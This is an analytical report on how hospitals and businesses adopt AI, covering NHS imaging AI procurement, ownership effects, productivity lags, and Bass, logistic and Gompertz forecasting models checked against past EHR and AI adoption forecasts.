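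England's National Health Service (NHS) is a test case for AI adoption when the government covers much of the cost. In July 2023 it launched a £21 million fund, about £320,000 per trust, to put AI for reading chest X-rays and CT scans into 66 trusts, the organizations that run its hospitals. The trusts bought the software through 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed ten of these networks through interviews, meetings and documents in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025).

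| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| In use at 24 of 66 trusts | – | November 2024 |
| In use at 43 of 66 trusts | – | June 2025 |

Choosing a product took longer than planned. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some selection panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their trusts, so some appointed a lead trust to do it and others left each trust to sign its own.

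The trusts then had to connect the software to their radiology systems. These systems differed between trusts, so suppliers and technicians often had to repeat the work at each one. Many trusts accepted safety and data-protection paperwork only if it followed their own templates, and some approval committees met infrequently. Clinical staff had little time to spare, especially in winter.

Work went more smoothly where someone had removed these obstacles in advance. One network had already moved its trusts to common software. Some trusts had a dedicated project manager to arrange meetings and chase approvals, while elsewhere clinical staff did this on top of their normal jobs. One trust's safety officer joined a project meeting to go through the hazard documents, which sped up approval.

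The three networks took between two and nine months after signing to start using the AI with patients, so adoption would appear months earlier if measured by contracts rather than by use.

Once the first trusts had started, others followed quickly. The share using the software rose from 36 percent in November 2024 to 65 percent in June 2025, a logistic growth rate of about 2 a year. But all 66 trusts had already joined the program, so this rate measures how fast they installed the software and is little evidence of how fast hospitals without funding would decide to buy it.

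The rules also limited how much time the software could save, because staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI's, which added a step. Most of any time saved would have to come from putting urgent scans first. Ramsay and colleagues finished their research too early to study daily use or costs. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out a plan to measure both in a second phase.

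### Which hospitals can bear the cost

Much of this work costs a small hospital about as much as a large one, which helps explain why large hospitals and members of hospital systems use AI more. A system of 20 hospitals that spends $2.5 million on a shared project pays $125,000 per hospital. In England, trusts that shared a contract but ran different software still had to connect the AI separately, which suggests that the saving depends on whether hospitals run the same software.

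Hospitals in systems had a smaller lead over independent hospitals with EHRs than with predictive AI. In 2008, 55 percent of hospitals in systems had contracted for an advanced EHR function, 7 percentage points more than independent hospitals, and by 2011 the two groups were level. In 2024, the gap for predictive AI was 49 points, although that survey asked about use, not contracts.

Ownership also matters, but the evidence is weaker. Friebel and colleagues used the AHA's general annual survey for 2024, which is separate from its IT survey, and counted a hospital as an adopter only if it had fully integrated AI in at least one area. After adjustment for size, location and other characteristics, 33.3 percent of hospitals owned by private equity firms were adopters, compared with 8.8 percent of other for-profit hospitals and 32.4 percent of not-for-profit hospitals, a group that included public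 ones.

The comparison is based on 22 adopters among 70 private-equity hospitals and 9 among 105 other for-profit hospitals. Only 31 percent of private-equity hospitals and 25 percent of other for-profit ones answered the AI questions. When the researchers compared hospitals within the same region and accounted for hospitals in the same system deciding together, the gap fell to 19.6 points, and a gap of zero was within the margin of error.

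Excluding hospitals that private equity firms had sold cut the gap to 9.4 points, which was also not statistically significant. Much of the original gap therefore came from low adoption at those hospitals. The firms may have sold their weaker hospitals, or the hospitals may have lost funding for technology after the sale. The survey covers a single year, so it can't show that private equity ownership causes hospitals to adopt AI.

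Friebel and colleagues suggest that private equity owners may bring capital that other for-profit hospitals lack. But they did not adjust for operating margin, the share of revenue a hospital keeps after its running costs, so their results don't show whether more profitable hospitals adopt sooner. *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations* (Ali, Prikshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research has found the effects of size and financial constraints to be "neither uniform nor consistently positive". A hospital with a healthy margin can more easily wait two years for a return, but its leaders must also want the tool.

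The same survey also shows that adoption rates depend on how adoption is defined. About a third of all responding hospitals counted as AI adopters in 2024, less than half the 71 percent that the AHA IT survey found for predictive AI alone. Friebel and colleagues excluded pilots and projects that hospitals were still expanding, while the IT survey used a less strict definition.

### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

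Installing a technology is often easier than getting productivity gains from it. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared computers with electric motors to explain why companies could install so much new equipment with so little gain in productivity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace what happened with electric motors in American factories.

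Steam or water power turned long overhead shafts in factories before electricity, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafting, an arrangement called group drive. Their buildings and machines still worked, so replacing them would not have been profitable, and the factories ran much as they had before.

In the 1920s, companies built many new plants and gave each machine its own motor (unit drive). Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that getting more output from the same capital and labor mattered more than the energy saved.

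Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electric motors already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, so most of the gain came after electricity had passed the midpoint of its adoption.

Economists use the term complementary investment for spending on the other things a technology needs before it pays off, such as new buildings, layouts and skills. Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Power from utilities had become much cheaper, and investment was strong. Real hourly wages in industry were also 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to use labor well.

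Even widespread use of a technology does not guarantee the same gain everywhere. British factories switched to electricity faster than American ones after the First World War and had largely caught up by the end of the 1930s. Yet British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think part of the difference lay in American managers' experience and in a supply of high school graduates who could learn one new routine after another.

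They also warned against using the electric motor to predict how computers would spread, and the same caution applies to AI. A hospital can change how doctors write notes without waiting for a building to wear out, but it has to take staff away from patients for training.

*Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation* (McAlearney, Sieck and colleagues, 2013) draws on interviews with staff at six organizations known for installing electronic health records well in doctors' offices. The organizations mapped and redesigned their routines first, to avoid carrying bad habits from paper into the software. They trained doctors, often had them enter data from their own patients' charts in advance, and usually planned for one to two months of lower productivity. One manager described guaranteeing doctors' payments for six weeks. A doctor who normally sees 20 patients a day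 and sees half as many for six weeks loses 300 visits, and the software's price doesn't include that loss.

### More use, the same profit

McKinsey's survey shows a similar delay with AI. In 2026, 37 percent of respondents said AI had added at least something to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Over that year, the share of AI-using organizations that had begun scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 percent, and the share of all organizations using it in three or more functions rose from 51 to 56 percent.

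Individuals reported much more benefit, with 80 percent of respondents who used AI in their own work saying it made them more productive. An hour saved adds to profit only if the company sells more or spends less as a result, and many workers probably use the time for tasks that bring in no money.

How much workers use AI also limits the possible gain. In August 2026 American workers used generative AI in about 5.3 percent of their working hours. If AI made those hours a fifth more productive, total output per hour would rise by about 1 percent, which most companies would struggle to detect in their accounts.

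Only about 6 percent of respondents attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Their organizations were far more likely than others to redesign work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. That fits the history of the electric motor, but it is weak evidence that redesigning work raises profits. Respondents estimated the profit effect themselves, and companies that are doing well can more easily afford to reorganize.

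About four in ten respondents whose organizations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, so AI may have had financial effects that the flat 37 percent doesn't reflect. Savings in one department can be too small to show in company-wide profit, or rising AI bills can offset them.

### What slows first use, and what slows depth

The main delay before an institution first uses AI is the one-time work of choosing a product, negotiating a contract, getting approval and connecting the software. In England these steps took most of a year even when money was available. Shared software and existing vendors shorten them, but cheaper models barely affect them.

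Training, checking and reorganizing work do more to limit how deeply an institution uses AI, because their cost rises with each new department. One English site decided to keep a formal log of which radiology staff had learned to use the AI. Staff recognized that a log would be much harder to manage in emergency departments, where the system has more users and they change more often.

In Friebel and colleagues' study, 77 percent of not-for-profit hospitals named cost and resources as a challenge and 72 percent named staff training. Among for-profit hospitals not owned by private equity, which had adopted far less AI, the shares were 57 and 49 percent. It seems likely that many hospitals discover these problems after they start using AI, because if the problems mainly prevented first use, the hospitals with the least AI should have reported them most often. But not-for-profit hospitals may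 be more willing to report problems.

Operating charges mostly affect how heavily institutions use AI, because they are small when ten people try a chatbot but large when software agents run all day. Further cuts in model prices should therefore help heavy users more than institutions that have yet to start. Large companies are pulling ahead in the use of agents. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue that were scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22 percent.

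## Fitting a forecasting model to adoption data

Most forecasts of adoption use one of three equations. All three produce an S-curve that rises to a ceiling, but the point of fastest growth differs between them, so they can give different forecasts from the same data.

### The logistic, Gompertz and Bass equations

The logistic curve is the one Griliches fitted to hybrid corn:

share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + b·t)))

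As before, K is the ceiling, a sets the timing, b is the growth rate, and e is the constant 2.718. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

The Gompertz curve climbs early and then approaches its ceiling slowly:

share(t) = K · e^(−B·e^(−C·t))

The Gompertz parameter b shifts the curve earlier or later, and c sets how quickly it rises. Adoption grows fastest at 37 percent of its ceiling, which suits a technology that a keen minority takes up quickly and everyone else slowly. The Gompertz rate c and the logistic rate b are on different scales, so they can't be compared.

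Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published his model in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer products. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that followed. The original is

dF/dt = (p + q·F) · (1 − F)

where F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so the share of all institutions is K × F. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly chance that a holdout adopts because of outside influences such as advertising or regulation. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance grows as others adopt. The solution is

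F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)·t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)·t))

with t counted from launch, when nobody has adopted. New adoptions peak at

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, new adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = ln(12.7)/0.41 = 6.2 years. At launch, eventual adopters take up the technology at a rate of 3 percent a year. By the peak, 46 percent of them have it, and the rest are adopting at about 20 percent a year. After ten years, 81 percent have it.

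Those two values are averages from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which combined 213 applications from 15 articles. People often use the averages for consumer products, but the applications covered more than one kind of innovation, and averages for household durables alone are lower.

### Fitting the coefficients or borrowing them

A forecaster with several years of data can estimate p, q and K directly. The oldest method regresses each year's new adopters on the running total of adopters and its square, then calculates p, q and K from the regression coefficients. It is easy but tends to understate q. Most researchers now prefer nonlinear least squares, which searches numerically for the values that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the data.

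Adoption forecasts are often based on little data. In *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006) fitted the Bass model to only three yearly readings of adoption in small medical practices, from 2001 to 2003. The last reading, 18.3 percent, was an average of four surveys. Estimating two coefficients from three readings leaves almost no data to test the fit. A forecast made in 2006 also could not have accounted for the HITECH payments that began in 2011.

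With little or no data, the forecaster borrows p and q from technologies that seem similar. Ford and colleagues quoted a q of 0.51 for ultrasound and 0.74 for mammography, both higher than they found for EHRs. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) derived new values of p and q for 34 products from the timing and height of each sales peak. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) estimated p and q for 32 household durables and also reported Bass's averages for eleven. *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2021) fitted the model to EHR adoption by hospitals in two countries. The last column applies the peak formula to each pair of p and q.

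| What spread | p | q | Years to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 213 applications | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| Bass's eleven consumer durables | 0.017 | 0.33 | 8.6 |
| 32 consumer durables | 0.0076 | 0.28 | 12.7 |
| CT scanners | 0.0039 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| Mammography | 0.0015 | 0.53 | 11 |
| Ultrasound | 0.0022 | 0.44 | 12 |
| EHRs, US hospitals | 0.02 | 0.58 | about 5.5 |
| EHRs, Chinese hospitals | 0.10 | 0.11 | under 1 |

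Published values differ even for the same technology. Albers has 0.53 for mammography where Ford and colleagues quote 0.74, and a p for CT scanners of 0.0039 where they quote 0.036. Rounding can distort the values as much. Ford and colleagues give p for ultrasound as 0.000, but adoption would peak after 14 years if the true value were 0.0004 and after almost 17 if it were 0.0001.

Average coefficients can also mislead. Two of the 32 durables, the electric knife and the trash compactor, account for more than half of the sum of the p values. The average coefficients imply a peak after 12.7 years, but the products that had peaked took an average of 19.6 years from launch to do so. Kohli and colleagues also studied only successful products, so borrowed coefficients describe how fast a technology spreads if it succeeds.

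Albers showed that averaging p, q and K separately can give poor results. He forecast sales of video recorders from a mix of color television (40 percent), radio (30) and telephone answering machines (30). Averaging the coefficients gave a curve that fitted sales up to the peak worse than a flat line at their mean, and it doubled the estimated value of the business. He then averaged each product's year of peak sales and the share of cumulative sales made in that year, and solved for p and q afterward. That curve explained 83 percent of the variation. Albers knew how video recorders had sold when he chose the mix, so a forecaster without that knowledge should expect to do worse, but the advice to average peak years still holds.

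The American hospital figures cover 2008 to 2017, when HITECH was paying for adoption, and their p and q sum to 0.60. Without the law, the growth rate would have been about 0.3, so applying the 0.58 to unsubsidized AI would include the subsidy's effect. The Chinese series starts in 2007, when 18.6 percent of hospitals already used an EHR. The Bass model assumes adoption starts from zero, so setting year zero too late makes the early adopters look like a sudden rush and the estimate of p too high. That may explain part of the difference between the countries, although Liang and colleagues credit Chinese government policy.

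### A forecast for American businesses

The Census Bureau's question about AI in any business function gives a short, consistent series. About 17 percent of firms said yes in November 2025 and 24 percent in October 2026. These two data points and an assumed ceiling on adoption are enough for a logistic forecast.

With a ceiling of 70 percent, ln(17/53) is −1.137 and ln(24/46) is −0.651. The difference is 0.486 over 11 months, so the growth rate is 0.53 a year. By October 2028 the logarithm would be −0.651 + 2 × 0.53, or 0.41, which gives adoption of 70 / (1 + e^(−0.41)), or 42 percent. The table repeats the calculation for three ceilings.

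| | Ceiling 40% | Ceiling 70% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per year | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| October 2027 | 31 | 33 | 34 |
| October 2028 | 35 | 42 | 45 |
| October 2029 | 38 | 50 | 57 |
| October 2031 | 39 | 62 | 77 |

The choice of ceiling barely changes the one-year forecast, but at five years the highest forecast is almost twice the lowest. Each curve passes exactly through both readings because a lower ceiling comes with a higher growth rate.

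The readings in between are not enough to determine which ceiling is right. Halfway through the period, the three curves give 20.3, 20.3 and 20.5 percent, while the Census figure can move by more than a point from one survey to the next. Fitting the curves to all 24 surveys with that wording, as Kent Applied tabulates them, changes the forecasts by at most about two points. The typical gap between curve and data is 0.45 points with a ceiling of 100 and 0.5 points with a ceiling of 40.

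There is some evidence against the lowest ceiling, 40 percent. With that ceiling, growth should have been fastest when adoption was at 20 percent, in the spring of 2026, and slower since. But the 12-week averages were 17.9, 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent, so growth was still speeding up in the fall. The same acceleration makes the fit keep improving as the ceiling rises, even beyond 100 percent, so a program left to choose the ceiling would return an impossible value. The acceleration could come from better AI products, seasonal patterns in how firms answer, or chance, and we couldn't infer from any of these where adoption will stop.

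The more common mistake is to estimate too low a ceiling. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observed level of adoption. Across twelve innovations, each 10 percent rise in observed adoption went with an increase of about 5 percent in the estimated ceiling and a drop of 10 percent in q. The estimates drifted the same way in simulated data, even when the Bass model was exactly right, because a short, noisy series contains too little information to estimate three coefficients. In realistic conditions, the method could put q 30 percent too high and the ceiling 20 percent too low, so that a true ceiling of 70 would be estimated as 56. Adding more coefficients made the drift larger in the six innovations they checked.

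The choice of equation also changes the forecast. A Gompertz curve through the same two readings, with a ceiling of 100, gives 41 percent in October 2028 and 65 percent in October 2031, compared with 45 and 77 for the logistic.

Evidence about the ceiling therefore has to come from outside the curve and use the same definition of adoption. The 69 percent adoption rate that Yotzov and colleagues found can't set a minimum for the ceiling of a Census series that counts adoption differently. Groups within the Census survey are a better guide. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI around the end of 2025. That rules out a ceiling of 40 percent for those firms, but not for the country. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of the total, so if 35 percent of them eventually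 adopted AI and every larger firm did, the national share would be 38 percent. The national ceiling therefore depends mostly on how much small businesses, such as those with five employees, stand to gain from AI.

Firms' own plans help forecast adoption only in the near future. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). But plans six months ahead can't help choose between the ceilings, because all three curves give between 27 and 29 percent for April 2027.

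### Adding a subsidy or a price cut

Bass and two colleagues extended the model in 1994 to include price. They multiplied the rate at which holdouts adopt by a term x(t):

(dF/dt) / (1 − F) = (p + q·F) · x(t)

x is 1 when nothing changes and rises above 1 when, for example, the price drops. Its effect is to speed up the clock. If x is 1.5 for two years, adoption covers three years' worth of the original curve in that time and stays a year ahead afterward. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, such a boost in years five and six would lift F at the end of year six from 44 to 55 percent.

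A price that falls by the same percentage every year makes x constant, which only multiplies p and q by a fixed factor. Coefficients fitted during a steady decline already include its effect, so adding a price term for AI models, whose prices have fallen steeply for years, would count the decline twice. A price term helps when the rate of decline changes.

In the logistic model, a forecaster can raise the growth rate, b, for the years a policy lasts. HITECH roughly doubled the growth rate of hospital EHRs. Suppose a subsidy did the same for AI in businesses from October 2027 to October 2029, with a ceiling of 70 percent. The forecast for October 2028 would rise from 42 to 50 percent, and the one for October 2031 from 62 to 67 percent. The gain shrinks because the subsidy speeds up adoption without raising the ceiling. The doubling is an assumption carried over from hospitals, so the result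 should be presented as a scenario beside the forecast without the subsidy. The forecaster also needs to consider when the effect would start, since hospitals began signing EHR contracts before any HITECH money arrived.

Some changes move the ceiling instead. A cheaper product can attract institutions that would never have bought it at the old price. Albers describes a 1996 study by Ihde of mobile phones in 17 European countries, in which a higher price lowered the number of eventual users. A legal requirement to adopt pushes the ceiling toward 100 percent of the institutions it covers. Confusing the two kinds of change does little harm to a two-year forecast but a great deal to a ten-year one.

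### What breaks the models

The standard Bass model assumes a fixed ceiling, but for AI, as for other general-purpose technologies, the ceiling probably moves. If the ceiling for American businesses rose from 40 percent now to 70 percent by 2031, adoption in 2031 would fall between the 39 and 62 percent in the table, depending on how early the increase came. Nobody could tell from the data at the time that the ceiling was rising, because growth toward a rising ceiling looks much like growth toward a high fixed one.

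The product can change as well. "AI" in a survey answer might have meant a sales forecast in 2023 and a software agent in 2026. In 1987, John Norton and Bass proposed giving each generation of a product its own curve, with newer generations drawing users from older ones. This method needs separate counts for each generation, which the AHA survey provides for predictive and generative AI but the headline Census question doesn't.

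The basic equations also assume that nobody quits, but a firm that stops using AI is no longer counted as a user in the Census survey. Langrené and colleagues describe a version by Guarnera and Sebastiani that subtracts a fixed fraction of adopters each period. With p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and 5 percent of users quitting each year, adoption would level off at 88 percent of the ceiling. A forecaster who ignored dropouts would mistake that level for the ceiling and miss that keeping more users could raise the plateau.

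A changed survey question skews the forecast by changing the estimated growth rate. Joining data from the old and new Census wordings inflates the rate to 0.7, which, with a ceiling of 100 percent, would raise the forecast for October 2031 from 77 to 91 percent.

### Three proposals from 2026

Several researchers have tried to build the peculiarities of AI into new models. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) stacks three logistic curves, one for each wave of the technology, under a ceiling that differs by industry and rises as AI improves. The curve for the third wave, autonomous agents, is 30 percent less steep than the curve for the second, because companies have given agents little independence in practice.

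Each of the three waves needs its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint, and two dozen Census surveys aren't enough to estimate even one wave's ceiling. Barr makes up for the missing data with assumptions and personally assigned scores, and says that nobody has yet established whether other raters would agree with the scores. In the main test, 2021 scores for ten companies had a rank correlation of 0.82 with later changes in their profit margins. With so few companies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. The test also concerns profit, so it provides little evidence about whether the model can forecast adoption. The stacked curves are best used for writing scenarios.

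*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fits Gompertz curves to the adoption of mobile phones, personal computers, broadband, electric vehicles and language models, and concludes that language models skipped the slow start of the usual S-curve. But it defines language model adoption unusually, as the number of people who speak a language for which at least one conversational model is openly available. A single multilingual release can therefore add hundreds of millions of "adopters", even if none of them has ever used it.

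The fitted speed can't be used in a forecast either, because Occhini and colleagues rescaled time for each technology by its standard deviation. This makes series of different lengths about equally wide on the chart. Their growth constant for language models is 1.31 per standard deviation, which would be about 0.9 a year for a series of five yearly readings but only 0.15 a year for a series of thirty. The paper's evidence on which languages AI serves doesn't depend on this comparison.

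Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, drop the assumption that growth ends in a plateau. They start from a logistic equation whose ceiling rises when related technologies develop, as better chips might raise the potential of language models. They simulated ten such technologies, each linked to about five others. Fast growth with weak links stagnated earlier and at a lower level than slow growth with strong links.

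They then added supply, demand and investment. With low investment and weak links, the market overshot at first and then settled. Making the links five times stronger produced irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapsed. The pattern resembles trading in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people bought and sold heavily around 2021.

Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameter values to illustrate these behaviors and did not calibrate them to real markets. Their model also tracks demand or performance, which can crash while most institutions keep using what they have bought. So it can't predict how likely a bust in AI adoption is or when one would happen. It does give a reason to include a scenario in which adoption falls, which none of the three standard equations can produce.

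## How past forecasts of adoption turned out

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the best guide to a forecast's likely error is how far off earlier forecasts were. Forecasts also need to be compared with a benchmark, and the simplest is the "same growth" rule, which assumes that the latest gain will repeat. If a technology gained 4 points last year, the rule predicts that it will gain 4 points this year and every year after. The rule requires only two measurements and no theory of adoption.

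The United States had about 955 CT scanners at the end of 1977, including about 480 installed that year. If installations had continued at 480 a year, there would have been about 2,100 scanners by May 1980, but the actual number was 1,471. This projection was too high because a constant rate doesn't account for the market filling up, but it was closer than GAO's warning of up to 2,500.

### Electronic records in doctors' offices

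In 2004 President Bush set a goal of electronic health records nationwide within ten years. Ford and colleagues fitted their 2006 Bass model partly to see whether small practices (ten or fewer doctors) would meet it. They correctly concluded that they would not.

The numerical forecasts also held up fairly well. One used the average of the surveys, and two others raised or lowered the readings by a standard deviation. All three predicted that adoption would flatten out around 2024, at 87, 90 or 95 percent. A Bass curve that starts around 1991 and passes through the average version's 18.3 percent in 2003 and 90 percent in 2024 reaches about 62 percent in 2014. The low and high versions give roughly 56 and 72 percent for 2014.

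The best outcome data for 2014 come from a telephone survey of 270,036 medical sites by the research firm SK&A, described in Health IT Answers' *Small Medical Offices Take Lead in Growth of EHR Adoption*. The survey found EHRs in 61 percent of all offices and 53.7 percent of single-doctor offices. The rate for practices with up to ten doctors was probably between the two. Ford and colleagues forecast the share of doctors with EHRs, which would be somewhat higher than the share of offices because larger practices were more likely to adopt them. Their middle forecast was therefore within a few points of the outcome.

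A 2009 update to the forecast used 13 studies from 2001 to 2008 and cut the figure for 2014 to 47 percent. It drew on more data than the original but was less accurate. Even in single-doctor offices, which were among the slowest to adopt, the rate was almost 7 percentage points higher than forecast.

The lower figure implies that adoption after 2003 had fallen behind the original curve. It then sped up after 2009, so the 2006 forecast was nearly right partly because two errors canceled out. The HITECH payments are the obvious explanation for the later surge, but they may not explain all of it. Mennemeyer's team estimated that the law raised doctors' use of any EHR by at most 7 percentage points. Adding 7 to 47 gives 54 percent, still at the bottom of the plausible range. In Medical Economics, SK&A's marketing director offered another explanation, which was that small practices could by then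 choose among more than 450 products. The 2009 model may also have treated a temporary slowdown as permanent.

The 2024 forecast can't be checked exactly against the federal survey figures that Barker and colleagues report, because those figures end in 2021 and cover office doctors in practices of every size. In 2021, about 78 percent of these doctors had a certified EHR, compared with about 84 percent on the reconstructed 2006 curve. The survey figure excludes doctors with uncertified systems, which makes the forecast look too high, but it includes doctors in large practices, which makes the forecast look too low. The forecast was probably not far off, but the available figures aren't enough to tell whether adoption exceeded 87 percent.

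The result was good, but the method had weaknesses. The equation had p and q but no separate ceiling, so it projected that adoption would approach 100 percent whatever the surveys showed. The three versions allowed only for disagreement among surveys. They left out the chance of a new law, although Ford and colleagues acknowledged that adoption might move in leaps if outside pressure increased.

### What the budget office expected from HITECH

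The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, made a much larger error in the other direction. *Forecasting the Use of Electronic Health Records* (Blavin and Buntin, 2013) reports that the office expected 85 percent of doctors to have an electronic health record system in 2014 with HITECH and 40 percent without it. For 2019, it expected 90 percent with HITECH and 65 percent without it.

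In 2014, 61 percent of offices had adopted, 24 points below the forecast. Counting offices instead of doctors can't explain a gap that large, and the certified share was still only about 78 percent in 2021. Most of the error probably came from overestimating the response to the money. The budget office expected the law to add 45 points by 2014, more than six times the largest effect Mennemeyer's team found.

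In an older set of models, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, assumed a much weaker response to price. They simulated a 50 percent subsidy lasting three years, with a price elasticity of −0.5, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by about half a percent. At that elasticity, halving the price would raise purchases by about 41 percent. They concluded that the subsidy would have a modest effect on doctors, which is closer to what Mennemeyer's team later measured. Nobody can check the forecast directly, because Congress did not pass that subsidy.

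### Eighteen experts in a conference room

Blavin and Buntin gathered 18 people from industry, medicine, research and government near Washington in November 2010, shortly before the HITECH payments began. Each panelist made a forecast before any discussion. The researchers then displayed the answers without names, the group debated the reasons for them, and staff presented the government's own scenarios. At the end of the second day, everyone forecast again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to let experts learn from one another without pressing them to agree.

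Discussion lowered the panel's average forecast for meeting the federal "meaningful use" standard in every group and year. It also brought individual answers closer together, though they still varied widely. For small primary care practices in 2015, the final answers ranged from 20 to 75 percent and averaged 45 percent.

In the second round, the panel also forecast how many doctors would have at least a basic EHR. For 2012, its average forecast was 62 percent of primary care doctors in large practices and 34 percent of those in small ones, or 38 percent when weighted by the number of doctors in each group. According to McAlearney and colleagues, EHR use in primary care offices rose from 22 percent in 2009 to 40 percent in 2012. The panel's baseline for 2009 works out to 20 percent, so the two definitions seem close enough to compare.

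The same-growth rule would have done far worse than the experts, who missed by 2 points. The share in primary care barely changed between 2008 and 2009, so repeating that gain gives 20 percent for 2012. The panel also had a government projection of about 30 percent for 2010. Repeating that 10-point rise from 2009 gives 50 percent for 2012. The experts' forecast fell between these two figures. They knew that payments were about to start, and they apparently judged doctors' response better than the budget office had.

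The panel's averages imply that 78 percent of all office doctors would have at least a basic EHR in 2019. The share with a certified EHR reached 78 percent by 2021, so the panel was probably within a few points again, allowing for the change of definition.

The panel's main forecast was that 65 percent of primary care doctors in large practices would achieve meaningful use by 2015. That is a much stricter test than having an EHR. The first version of the standard required a doctor to meet 15 core objectives and five more from a list of ten, and a tougher version began in 2014. Around 2012, only 27 percent of the office doctors who planned to apply for payments had systems capable of meeting even the first version. The panel's averages for 2012 come to 20 percent of all office doctors, which is compatible with that figure. Checking the 65 percent forecast would require a count of doctors who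 met the standard in 2015, split by specialty and practice size. Using the share of doctors with an EHR instead would confuse two definitions and could make the forecast look better or worse than it was.

### Hospital records to 2035

*Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) makes forecasts mostly for years still to come. It uses yearly data from 2006 to 2014 on about 5,200 hospitals, rated on an industry scale from 0 to 7. A hospital at Stage 5 has replaced X-ray film with digital images. At Stage 6, doctors write structured notes electronically and staff check drugs by bar code. At Stage 7, the hospital no longer uses paper charts and can readily share records with other organizations.

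One forecast used a version of the Bass model in which hospitals upgrade from one generation of a product to the next. It predicted that the number of hospitals at Stage 5 would peak in 2019 and the number at Stage 6 in 2026, with most hospitals at Stage 5 or above by 2020. It also predicted that more than 2,200 hospitals would remain at Stage 6 through 2035, and that most hospitals would not have reached Stage 7 by then.

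The 2019 and 2020 predictions can be tested directly against the same survey's stage counts for those years. The share of hospitals with an EHR can't replace those counts, because a hospital could have a certified EHR and still be at a middle stage. Data-sharing figures partly test the Stage 7 prediction, since Kharrazi and colleagues named poor exchange between hospitals as one of the main obstacles to reaching that stage. The share of hospitals that at least sometimes exchanged records in all four ways Barker and colleagues track tripled between 2014 and 2023. That obstacle therefore shrank quickly, but exchanging records sometimes is easier than doing so readily, and Stage 7 also requires a hospital to give up paper charts.

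The long-range part of the forecast is weakly supported. Very few hospitals had reached Stages 6 and 7 by 2014, and Kharrazi and colleagues declined to interpret the coefficients for those stages. The model explained 91 percent of the variation in the historical data, but that figure measures how well the model fit the stages hospitals had already passed through.

The other reason is that the forecast assumes no new policy and no dramatic technical advance. Its example of an advance that would change the curves is "effective Natural Language Processing or Artificial Intelligence." After the data ended, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, which discouraged organizations from blocking the exchange of records, and by 2025, 61 percent of hospitals had integrated generative AI with their EHRs. Even if the 2019 and 2020 figures prove accurate, the forecast for 2035 now describes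 conditions that no longer hold.

### Businesses' plans to use AI

BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so each survey's forecast can later be checked against actual use. Highfill and Samuels made this comparison for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. At first, firms adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected pace. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, reports an average error within 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries.

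A forecast error of two percentage points matters more when 4 percent of firms use AI than when a fifth do. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed. From a starting share of 3.7 percent, that means they forecast at least 4.6 percent and the actual share was 4.2 percent. A forecast of no growth would have missed by about the same amount, half a percentage point.

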